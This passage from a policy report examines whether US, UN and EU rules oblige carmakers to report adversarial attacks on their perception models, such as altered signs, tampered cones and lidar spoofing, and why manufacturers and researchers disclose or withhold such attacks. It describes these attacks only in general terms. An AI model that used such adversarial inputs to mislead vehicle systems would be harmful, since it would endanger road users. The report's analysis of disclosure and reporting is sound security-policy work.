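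It is less clear that the yearly report must cover misreadings of altered signs. A manufacturer could include altered signs in its risk assessment and still classify a particular misreading as a performance limit under ISO 21448, which would put it outside the manufacturer's cyber security monitoring. Approval authorities could settle the question through the regulation's procedure for agreeing on a common interpretation.

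The other two ways to cause a wrong output fit the annex better. Spoofing a lidar is interference with a sensor on almost any reading, even if the remedies don't match. Tampering with a model before the manufacturer distributes it fits entry 12.3, which covers software manipulated before an otherwise intact update process.

### Crash reports in the United States

The main US duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to companies that the regulator has named and served with the order, 106 of them according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They include carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators. A company must report a crash on a public road if its Level 2 or automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash meets one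 of these thresholds:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck, or an airbag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Damage expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
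| No physical impact | No report | No report |

The thresholds in the first two rows apply to everyone involved in the crash, not just the company's own car. A car can count as involved without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the operator has to report the crash.

The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, which the order defines broadly enough to include an unverified complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. But a company doesn't have to report a crash it never hears about, and it is more likely to miss one involving a privately owned car with driver assistance than one involving a robotaxi that sends data to its operator.

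The reporting criteria don't depend on why the system made an error. Manufacturers must report a crash caused by an altered sign just as they would one caused by a dirty camera, but they don't have to report an altered sign that causes no crash. In 2026 NHTSA considered public comments on the order and left it unchanged. It objected that reports of near misses, or of impacts that automation prevented, would increase the burden on industry. The agency can still learn of such cases from complaints and the press, and open an investigation.

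### What reaches the public, and when

NHTSA publishes the crash reports on its website and updates them monthly. It removes personal information, and companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. For the written account, a company must mark the passages it considers confidential and justify the request.

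The written account is also the natural place to mention a suspected attack, because NHTSA says companies can add details there that the rest of the form doesn't ask for. If a company described the altered sign and successfully claimed confidentiality for that passage, the regulator would know about the attack, but the public entry would describe only a crash. The attack would then not count as recorded under the definition of *q*.

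Timing also affects what a report contains. Suppose a robotaxi drives into a closed lane on 3 March because someone has altered the traffic cones, and a passenger goes to hospital. If the operator learns of the incident that day, its report is due by 8 March, when its engineers may know only that the car failed to detect some cones. If they discover on 20 April that someone had altered the cones, the operator must update the written account by 15 May, provided the discovery counts as materially new information.

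If the crash hurts nobody and only dents a door, the first report is due on 15 April instead. The operator must update reports only for crashes in the five-day category, so it could discover the altered cones on 20 April and leave the public entry unchanged.

Even where updates are mandatory, NHTSA expects companies to need them for only about 9% of the five-day reports on Level 2 systems and 4% of those on automated driving systems. It allows two hours to compile and submit each report, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information manager. That time doesn't include investigating the crash, so the estimates don't show how hard companies look for a cause, but they suggest that many reports will be submitted before anyone has examined a sign or a cone.

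NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,400 on automated driving systems. Anyone who searches these reports for attacks should treat the categories with some caution, because NHTSA warns that companies sometimes reported one type of system as the other under earlier versions of the order.

### How long the order lasts

The duty under the third amended order lasts three years from 24 April 2025, until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* gives April 2026 as the expiry date, which doesn't match the current order. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, an overview dated 19 November 2026, mentions no change to the order.

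Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information of this kind, and companies don't have to respond to a request that lacks a valid approval number. The budget office last approved the crash reports in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA announced that it would ask the office to reinstate the approval for another three years. The order has not expired, but a company could try to contest having to file a report that fell due during a gap in the approval.

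NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment on its scope. Separately, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, but the agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Federal performance standards for such vehicles are still some way off. NHTSA announced a three-year project in July to gather the data for them, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

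### Defects and recalls

US manufacturers have a separate duty to report safety defects, whether or not a crash has occurred. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety-related defect, and NHTSA publishes the recall documents. This is the most public of the US duties, but it starts only when the manufacturer decides that a defect exists.

To treat a car's response to altered signs as a defect, the manufacturer would have to conclude that the response creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. That conclusion is reasonable if a few marks on a sign can make thousands of cars accelerate by 30 km/h. If the effect occurs only in certain light and drivers can easily correct it, the manufacturer has a case for calling it a known limit of driver assistance. A manufacturer can also accept that a demonstration is genuine and still decide against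 a repair, as Tesla did with the weakness that McAfee found in its older cars. A recall notice might describe the weakness without mentioning that anyone had exploited it.

Larger manufacturers also send NHTSA early-warning data every quarter, including counts of complaints and property damage claims, and details of deaths and injuries that a claimant blames on a defect. NHTSA publishes part of this data. A complaint that "the car sped up by itself" could be counted without anyone checking what the camera had detected.

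The EU's type-approval law has a similar rule. A manufacturer that learns of a serious risk in its vehicles must inform the authorities immediately, and recalls generally become public. The duty to inform, here too, applies whether or not an attacker caused the risk.

### UN and EU rules on assisted and automated driving

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for Level 2 driver assistance. The manufacturer must monitor these systems in use and notify the approval authority of safety-critical occurrences without unreasonable delay. It must also submit a report at least once a year. The duty to notify applies whatever the cause, so a manufacturer could report the effects of an attack without recognising that it was one.

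UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, has a comparable requirement to report critical incidents such as collisions. The UN's forum for vehicle rules has also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems and planned to vote on it in June 2026. A new UN regulation normally enters into force at least six months after adoption and formal notification, so this one would not have applied in early December even if the vote was held on schedule.

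EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to report regularly on how the vehicles perform in service and to report critical occurrences separately. Critical occurrences include collisions in which someone needs medical attention or an airbag deploys. The reports go to the authorities and are not routinely added to a public database like the one in the United States.

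### Why the EU AI Act mostly doesn't apply

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but this duty doesn't cover a vehicle's pedestrian detector. Article 2(2) exempts AI systems in products that come under certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle type approval, from nearly all of the act's duties, and Article 73 is not among the few provisions that still apply. When the EU writes new vehicle rules, it must take the act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account, but these don't include the duty to report incidents.

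The act could still apply to cars indirectly, because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents. If a carmaker built such a model into its driving software and an altered sign then led to a death, the company that supplied the model might have to report the death. Sign recognisers and obstacle detectors trained for one task are not general-purpose models, so this duty would apply mainly to driving systems that combine vision and language.

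### Three cases

The differences between these duties are easiest to see by applying them to the same kind of attack with increasingly serious results:

1. **The driver corrects the error.** A car with Level 2 assistance reads an altered 50 sign as 80 and accelerates. The driver brakes, and nothing else happens.
2. **A minor crash.** The driver brakes too late and scrapes a crash barrier. The repair costs $3,000, nobody is hurt, no airbag deploys and the driver continues home.
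3. **A robotaxi injures someone.** The robotaxi misses the altered cones and hits a barrier, and a passenger goes to hospital.

| Duty | Driver corrects the error | Minor crash with Level 2 | Injury in a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, yearly report | Only if the manufacturer detects it and classes it as an attack | Same | Same, but detection is more likely |
| US standing order | No, because there was no crash | No, because it is below the thresholds | Yes, within 5 days of notice |
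| US defect notification | Only if the manufacturer finds a safety defect | Same | Same |
| US early-warning data | Perhaps as one complaint in a total | Perhaps as one damage claim in a total | Yes, if a claim blames a defect and the manufacturer is large enough |
| UN Regulation 171 | Unlikely as a separate notification | Only if it counts as safety-critical | Doesn't apply |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Yes, as a critical occurrence |
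| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | No |

A real event happens in one place, so only some rows would apply to it. In the first case, the attack changed how the car behaved, but no authority anywhere is certain to hear of it.

Whether the second case must be reported depends heavily on the level of automation. If a robotaxi scraped the same barrier, its operator would have to report it by the middle of the next month, even if the damage came to only $200. With Level 2 assistance, the crash would become reportable if the car touched a pedestrian or an airbag deployed. Neither the level of automation nor the outcome of the crash would affect how easily anyone could discover the altered sign.

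Only the third case is sure to produce a report on the individual event, if the operator complies. But the duty is to report a crash, so the public entry might record only that a robotaxi drove into a closed lane.

### A common format for AI security incidents

Even organisations that want to report an attack on an AI system have had no agreed way to describe it. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues propose a common format in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2026). They interviewed twelve specialists about what a report should contain, compared the answers with existing databases and revised the format in several rounds.

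The format separates vulnerabilities from incidents, because one weakness can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses. The vulnerability record covers the model, its version, its intended use, and where its data and code came from. The incident record covers what happened, which protections were in place, what harm resulted, and whether other systems might be affected. Those who file reports can remain anonymous.

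Here is how some of the fields might look for the injured robotaxi passenger:

| Field | Possible entry | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The detector installed on the day | The operator or its supplier |
| Access | The attacker could change only what the sensors picked up | Whoever examines the cones |
| Security measures | Comparison of camera and lidar detections | The operator |
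| Attacker's intent | Not established | Perhaps the police |
| Resulting harm | Injury to a passenger | The operator and the hospital |
| Security impact | Loss of integrity, because the detector missed the cones | The operator |
| Generalisation | Other cars with the same detector may be vulnerable | The detector's developer, after tests |

No single organisation could complete the record alone. Early reviewers told Bieringer and colleagues that the format was bureaucratic and had fields for information that reporters might not have or might not want to share outside their company. The researchers accept that users may need to leave some fields out, and haven't decided which should be compulsory.

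In the intent field, reporters state whether there is evidence that someone caused the incident on purpose. The two sample answers are a "yes" and a "no" with reasons. Neither fits a case whose cause is still undetermined, so reporters who can't prove intent may choose "no".

The definition of an incident is also narrower than that of an effective attack. Bieringer and colleagues count an event as an incident only if it affects the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and so leads to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of rights. The altered sign would therefore not normally be an incident if the driver corrects its effect, although the format could record the weakness as a vulnerability. The definition is too broad in another respect, because it doesn't mention an attacker, so the researchers rely on the field for intent to exclude accidents.

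In a trial, three of the researchers independently described the same five incidents. The overlap between their descriptions, measured as shared labels divided by all labels used, averaged 0.71. They disagreed most about how to classify harm. ChatGPT's records overlapped with the researchers' by about 0.55. The trial doesn't show how well the format would work for a carmaker's staff, because it covered only five incidents and the participants had helped to design the format.

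The researchers themselves report that ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology, selected the format in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on sharing AI security information. They call the standard "established" in one place but elsewhere discuss what could follow if ETSI accepts the format, so the standard's status is uncertain. Such standards are normally voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

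A shared format could still help, because most databases of AI incidents rely on news coverage. Bieringer and colleagues compare nine collections. Only one draws on anonymous reports, and it has 32 entries. They expect first-hand reports to become more common as laws such as the AI Act make reporting compulsory, but the exemption for type-approved vehicles removes much of that pressure on carmakers. A carmaker could use the format for its yearly report under Regulation 155, but the public would see the report only if the carmaker or the authority released it.

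## Manufacturers' reasons to disclose or stay silent

The law rarely forces a manufacturer to disclose an attack publicly, so outsiders will often learn of one only if the company chooses to tell them. Suppose the maker of the car on the country road has investigated several odd speed readings from the same place. Its engineers have photographed the sign and have good evidence that somebody altered it to mislead cameras. Nobody has crashed there, and no regulator or journalist has asked about it.

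### The costs of each choice

A manufacturer that discloses an attack may have to recall the cars. A recall costs little if a software update solves the problem, but the older Teslas in McAfee's test couldn't be fitted with the newer hardware. Disclosure also helps people who sue over past crashes, because it shows that the company's cars misread altered signs and that the company knew this by a certain date. Some buyers may switch to a competitor that has kept quiet about the same weakness in its own cars. Other people may copy the attack once they hear that it works in traffic, even if the company doesn't explain how.

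When a manufacturer discloses that a tampered road sign fooled its cars, other carmakers can check whether their cars misread it too, and road authorities can look for similar signs. But most of this benefit goes to others while the manufacturer bears the costs, so it has little financial reason to disclose unless it expects competitors to do the same.

Disclosure can also shift the blame from a defect to a criminal. This helps a manufacturer little when nobody is blaming it for anything, but far more when a crash has made the news and the victim's family has sued. The company then has good reason to look for an attacker and to announce that it has found one. Manufacturers are therefore more likely to disclose an attack behind a well-known crash than one that nobody else has noticed.

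Concealing an attack costs a manufacturer nothing unless somebody finds out. The manufacturer may then face penalties, lose its permits and do worse in court. If disclosure costs *D*, exposure costs *P* and the chance of exposure is *r*, silence is cheaper on average whenever *rP* < *D*. For example, if disclosure would cost $30 million and the chance of exposure is 5%, disclosure is cheaper only if exposure would cost more than $600 million.

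By comparison, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, gives a maximum civil penalty of about $139 million for a related series of failures to answer the regulator's questions. Even if exposure cost that much, silence would be cheaper unless the chance of exposure was above about 22%. That chance is probably much lower if the attack involved a sign that a road crew has since replaced. Conscience and fear of prosecution may also influence the engineers and managers involved.

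### Why silence should give a company away

Economists have a well-known argument that companies can't profit from hiding bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In a simple example, five carmakers' cars suffered 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 attacks last year. Buyers know these numbers but not which number belongs to which carmaker, so they assume the average, 2, for any company that says nothing.

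The carmakers with 0 and 1 do better by publishing their numbers. Buyers then know that the silent companies have 2, 3 or 4 attacks, an average of 3, so the carmaker with 2 publishes as well. The average for the remaining two is 3.5, which gives the carmaker with 3 a reason to publish. Only the carmaker with 4 is still silent, so buyers can work out its number. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument depends on four premises:

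1. Each company knows its own number, and buyers know that it does.
2. It can prove the number to them.
3. Proving it costs nothing.
4. Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) attributes full unravelling, in which senders disclose everything they know, to three conditions: disclosure is costless, the sender is known to be informed, and receivers are sceptical of silence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) adds that the sender must be able to prove any true claim.

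All four premises are doubtful for attacks on cars. Disclosure has the costs described above, and even a modest cost leads companies with bad enough news to withhold it. A carmaker that has had no attacks can't easily prove it. Its monitoring may have found nothing only because it can't recognise an altered sign. Most of the car owners in the online survey didn't suspect an attack even after watching one, so few customers are likely to notice that a carmaker publishes no attack figures.

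### Companies that may not know

The premise that every company knows its own number is the most clearly false. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops short if a company might have no information to disclose, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something or doesn't know.

Suppose there are 100 carmakers, and attackers have misled cars made by 10 of them. Twenty carmakers investigate, and two find an attack. Assume, in the theory's favor, that the other 18 can prove they had none and publish the proof. The two that found an attack stay silent, as do the 80 that did not investigate, eight of which were attacked without knowing it.

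A buyer who understands all this sees 82 silent companies, of which 10 have had an attack. The chance that a given silent company has had one is therefore 12.2%, barely above the 10% that the buyer would have assumed anyway. The result changes as more companies investigate:

| Companies that investigate | Silent companies | Silent companies hiding an attack | Chance that a silent company has had an attack |
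|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82 | 2 | 12.2% |
| 50 | 55 | 5 | 18.2% |
| 80 | 28 | 8 | 35.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

If *a* is the share of companies that have had an attack and *i* the share that investigate, the chance in the last column is *a* / (1 − *i*(1 − *a*)). Buyers can be certain that a silent company has had an attack only if they know that every company has investigated.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the law professors Polinsky and Shavell (2010) build their model of product safety on the same idea. In the model, companies with bad news benefit because they can't be told apart from companies that don't know their products' risks, while the ignorant companies are wrongly suspected of hiding something. An ignorant company would like to prove its ignorance, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor couldn't certify it. Although an auditor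 can examine an existing report, it can't easily establish that no engineer ever wrote one.

### Hiding an attack and never looking for one

A company can keep an attack out of the public record by hiding it or by never investigating. Hiding it is riskier, because photographs, emails or employees' testimony may come out in a lawsuit, and a false report to a regulator can be a crime. A company that never investigated avoids these risks and can truthfully say that it knows of no attacks.

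Interviews from before Regulation 155 suggest that ignorance was common in other industries. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations that used machine learning. Of the 25 that answered a question about tools to secure their models, 22 lacked them, and only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". None of the organisations named physical adversarial inputs as its main worry, perhaps because none made products such as cars or drones. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about carmakers, which Regulation 155 has since given a legal reason to look for attacks.

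### How a duty to disclose can discourage investigation

Requiring companies to publish what they know is meant to prevent concealment. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller can escape liability under such a duty either by disclosing what it learns or by not learning it.

Suppose a carmaker loses $100 million in sales if buyers are certain that its cars have been attacked, and proportionally less if they are unsure. An investigation costs $5 million for 20 of the 100 carmakers and $50 million for the rest, whose data is less organized. No carmaker knows beforehand which of the two amounts its investigation would cost.

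If disclosure is voluntary, a company that doesn't investigate stays silent and loses $12.2 million because buyers think there is a 12.2% chance it has a problem. A company that investigates has a 90% chance of good news, which it can disclose to avoid this loss. If the news is bad, it stays silent and loses the same $12.2 million. Investigating therefore saves an average of 0.9 × $12.2 million, or about $11 million, before the cost of the investigation. Only the 20 companies that can investigate for $5 million do so.

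If the law requires companies to publish whatever they find, and they all obey, buyers know that a silent company hasn't investigated. They put the chance of an attack at 10%, which costs the company $10 million. A company that investigates has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing $100 million, so it also loses $10 million on average. Investigating therefore gains it nothing, and no company spends even $5 million to do it.

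No attack becomes public under either rule. But under voluntary disclosure, two of the 10 companies know they have been attacked and can respond, while under the duty to disclose, none of them know.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, a duty to disclose always makes investigating less valuable to companies, so they acquire less information. Investigating still has some value, because a company that knows its risk can adjust its price. The duty also lets buyers see the bad news that companies do have, and society can be better off with the duty or without it.

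*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that requiring sellers to disclose information is socially desirable, because voluntary disclosure gives them too much reason to investigate. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat) showed that such a requirement no longer produces the best outcome if owners know more than buyers even before investigating, a condition that describes carmakers fairly well.

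A carmaker has another reason to investigate that Polinsky and Shavell leave out. In their model, a company can't use what it learns to make the product safer, but a carmaker can retrain its sign recogniser. So engineers have a strong reason to find out which signs the cars misread, but much less reason to find out whether somebody altered those signs on purpose.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for all harm regardless of how careful it was, so buyers don't need to worry about the risk, and in the basic model a duty to disclose makes no difference. The company still has reason to learn about the risk because it pays for the harm. A robotaxi operator is probably closer to this position than the maker of a Level 2 car, since it can't blame a driver. Polinsky and Shavell find that strict liability can even give a company reason to disclose bad news when customers can take precautions.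 A driver who knows that signs may mislead the car can watch the speed limit, but a robotaxi passenger can do little with the same warning.

### Whether a duty to monitor solves the problem

If companies respond to a disclosure duty by not investigating, the law could also require them to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would work if the government could regulate investigation perfectly, because a duty to disclose would then not affect how much companies found out. If all 100 carmakers in the example had to investigate thoroughly and publish the results, all 10 attacks would become public.

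Regulators know too little to decide how much manufacturers should investigate the risks of their products. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US bicycle makers, who must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Regulation 155 leaves more to the manufacturer, which could probably comply without examining any case in which a vehicle misread a road sign.

Suppose ten carmakers each suffer one attack on a learned component, and the monitoring that regulators accept detects only one in ten such attacks. On average, one carmaker will find its attack, and the other nine will truthfully report that their monitoring found nothing. If the public takes those reports as proof of safety, the nine may benefit from the duty to report.

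A duty to monitor therefore solves the problem only to the extent that someone checks how good the monitoring is. Regulators can demand documents and testimony to help them find out what a company knows. To judge how hard it looked, they could put altered signs on a test track, have ordinary cars drive past, and see how many of the misreadings reach the manufacturer's security staff. Regulation 155 doesn't specify such a test. Publishing the exact signs beforehand would be risky, because a manufacturer could train its software to recognise only those.

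### Fiat Chrysler and Cruise

The following cases show how companies have dealt with bad news about their vehicles, though none involves an attack on a learned component.

In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a conventional hack to take control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile data connection while a *Wired* journalist, who had agreed to the demonstration, was driving it. Fiat Chrysler had known of the weakness for months and had already released a software update, which owners or dealers had to install. Three days after *Wired* published the story, the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

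In its announcement, Fiat Chrysler said it had found no defect and emphasised that unauthorised remote manipulation was a crime, although no criminal attack had occurred. The company issued the recall only when it could no longer stay silent, which fits the cost comparison above. Still, such a large recall over a demonstration shows that a manufacturer may have to act without any malicious attack on record.

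Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, gave federal regulators an incomplete account of a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle ran her over and stopped, then failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet while pulling over. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees left out the dragging when they described the crash to NHTSA the next morning. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing.

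The written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the written account, even in a later report ten days after the crash. The video contradicted that account, but if a company left an altered sign out of its report, NHTSA might have no evidence to contradict it.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record and agreed to pay another $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperate, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. They credited the company for its internal investigation, for publishing the findings, and for making sure the employees responsible no longer worked there.

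Cruise's other losses were much larger than the $2 million in fines. Three weeks after the crash, California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits, partly because the department said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The crash itself and the company's earlier difficulties contributed to these losses, as did the omission. But a robotaxi operator depends on permits that a regulator can suspend within weeks, so it probably has more reason to be candid than a carmaker that has already sold its cars.

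### Disputes over Tesla's crash data

The largest of these disputes began with a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot drove through a T-junction at about 60 mph, killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The driver admitted his phone had distracted him. According to IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash*, Tesla said it couldn't recover certain Autopilot data from the car, but a specialist working for the victims' lawyers extracted it. The data showed that the car had detected the people but not braked.

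In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including about $200 million in punitive damages (Ifeng, 2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict. Three state attorneys general have asked the appeals court to overturn it or to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (about $129 million).

The $243 million verdict was about how Tesla designed and marketed Autopilot, not about withholding data. But the recovered data undermined Tesla's defence, and an investigator might recover data on an attack in the same way. The verdict also suggests that blaming an attacker may protect manufacturers less than they hope. Jurors held Tesla partly liable even though the driver was plainly at fault, and a jury could do the same if someone had altered a sign. In November 2026, Tesla was still arguing on appeal that the driver's recklessness caused the crash,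 not any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

In a separate dispute, NHTSA opened an audit on 19 August 2025 because Tesla had filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. The regulator's letter of October 2025 lists more than 100 of them. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. If that is right, Tesla didn't know about the crashes in time. An outsider can't distinguish this from a company that knew and waited, which is the difficulty Dye described.

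In its audit, NHTSA asked Tesla how it finds out about crashes, when its systems had failed, and what it does with a complaint that its own data doesn't confirm. The last question would also matter for a driver who says that the car "sped up by itself". Tesla replied in November 2025 and asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts from the public (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). A search in late 2026 found no document closing the audit, so its outcome is unclear.

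Tesla has also withheld parts of the reports from the public. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cars that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. In both reports, Tesla redacted all three items that companies can ask NHTSA to withhold, including the written account. Nothing suggests an attack in either case, but an attack wouldn't be visible in the public entries.

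Disclosure can make a company's technology look better. Tesla redacted the accounts of its robotaxi crashes until they became public in May 2026. The accounts show that remote human operators were driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Without those accounts, a reader of the crash data would probably have blamed the software.

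Lawsuits can reveal information that isn't in regulators' databases. In July 2026, a Florida judge ordered a Tesla engineer to disclose all publicly reported incidents in an internal database (Minsky, 2026, *Tesla Told To Disclose Reported Events In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). But a company can pay to settle a lawsuit before trial. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla settled one over a fatal 2023 crash that had prompted a defect investigation. Tesla's reasons aren't public, and companies settle for many reasons besides secrecy.

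### Confidential sharing through Auto-ISAC

Carmakers can also warn each other without telling the public. In 2015 they founded the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC), where manufacturers and suppliers exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities. Members can submit reports anonymously and limit how widely recipients may share them.

Sharing an attack privately through Auto-ISAC avoids several drawbacks of public disclosure. If the maker of the country-road car sends the group its photographs of the sign, other members can test their own cameras and search their data for similar signs. Customers don't hear about it, potential imitators probably don't either, and competitors may not learn whose cars misread the sign. The company also has more reason to expect help in return, because other members can warn it about future attacks.

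Auto-ISAC members can share only what they know, so the group can't help with attacks that nobody has investigated. Sharing with the group also doesn't replace reporting to regulators, though a company may find it easier to be frank with fellow engineers than with an authority that can order a recall. Outsiders can't see confidential warnings, so every carmaker in the group could know about the altered sign and the public record would still contain no attacks.

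## Researchers' reasons to disclose or hold back

Manufacturers can keep their findings private, so most public evidence about attacks on production cars comes from outside researchers. A researcher who finds a way to attack a car can publish the result, report it privately to the manufacturer, do both or do neither. That choice depends on careers, money and legal worries as well as safety, and it affects which weaknesses owners and regulators hear about.

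### Rewards and restraints

Universities judge academics largely by what they publish, and showing that a sticker fools a real car makes a better paper than showing that it fools a model on a laptop. Newspapers may also cover the result, as they did McAfee's and Tencent's, which gives a security company free publicity. Publication can put pressure on a manufacturer that has ignored a private warning.

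Getting cars to test is an obstacle. Wang and colleagues had to borrow or rent all four cars for their tests on the car-park roof. Driving past 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car, because someone had to return to the start after every pass and change the stickers by hand. A research model is free to download and can process thousands of images in that time. This helps explain why only two of the six earlier studies on their list tested a production car. Researchers who hope to get cars, data or funding from manufacturers also have reason to stay on good terms with them.

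Tests must not endanger other people. Wang and colleagues made sure that the roof was empty and that nobody could see the stickers from a public road. An altered sign on a public road could mislead other people's cars, and tampering with a traffic sign is generally a crime in the United States, whatever the purpose.

It is less clear how anti-hacking law applies, since Calo and colleagues found arguments for and against applying it even to a malicious alteration. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but manufacturers can still sue researchers.

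Researchers who want to look inside a car's software, as Tencent's team did with the Autopilot computer, have to consider copyright law. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted programs, though a sticker test on an unmodified car doesn't break any. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and one for good-faith security research has covered cars since 2016. The Librarian renewed it in October 2024, and it comes up for renewal again in October 2027.

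To qualify for the exemption, researchers must have obtained the device lawfully or have its owner's permission, and they must work in a setting designed to avoid harm. The exemption doesn't protect them against claims under other laws. It also covers only research into security flaws, and a manufacturer could argue that misreading an altered sign isn't a security flaw. Mobileye's response to McAfee suggests that some companies would make that argument.

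Researchers also worry that a paper will help attackers, which depends largely on whether manufacturers can fix the weakness before the paper appears. Tesla declined to fix the older cars in McAfee's test, so a public account of the sticker remained useful to attackers for as long as those cars were on the road. Researchers can publish success rates and withhold the attack pattern, but then nobody can check their result, and manufacturers they haven't contacted can't test their own cars against it.

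### A software bug from report to publication

*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the manufacturer of a weakness first and publishing after an agreed time. With an ordinary software bug, it might go like this:

1. A researcher finds that a malformed file crashes a car's infotainment system and lets her run her own commands on it. She writes a short program that produces the effect every time.
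2. She sends the manufacturer the program and the number of the affected software version, and tells nobody else.
3. The manufacturer's engineers run the program, see the same effect and trace it to a line of code that fails to check the file's length.
4. Both sides agree on a publication date, perhaps three or four months away.
5. The engineers correct the line and run the program again. It no longer works.
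6. The manufacturer sends the update to its cars.
7. The researcher publishes her findings. The bug often gets a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability.

The security industry developed this procedure over about 40 years, and it has often shortened the time between discovery and repair, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

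The procedure depends on the manufacturer fixing reported bugs. *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2026* (Bieri, 2026) describes how Bieri's team prepared to attack an Alpine infotainment system at a hacking contest in January. Alpine had fixed none of the bugs that earlier contestants had used to run their own code on its systems, so the team's program from the year before still gave them control of the device. However, the contest rules required them to find a new bug for their entry.

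### The same procedure for a sticker

A researcher who finds a sticker that hides a stop sign from a car can't send the manufacturer a program that reproduces the effect every time. The sticker may work at noon and fail at dusk, so her report has to include the sticker and state the lighting, distance, speed and software version. If the manufacturer's engineers try it on a cloudy day and the car recognises the sign, they may close the case.

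A researcher may also have trouble finding the right company to tell, because the carmaker may not have trained the sign recogniser. In McAfee's test, Mobileye's camera misread a sign and Tesla's cruise control acted on the reading, so either company could have asked the other to fix the problem. Other brands may use the same supplier's camera, and they need the warning too. Tesla's *Product Security* policy allows it to forward a report to another vendor without consulting the researcher, but a supplier that received the report would still have to warn its other customers.

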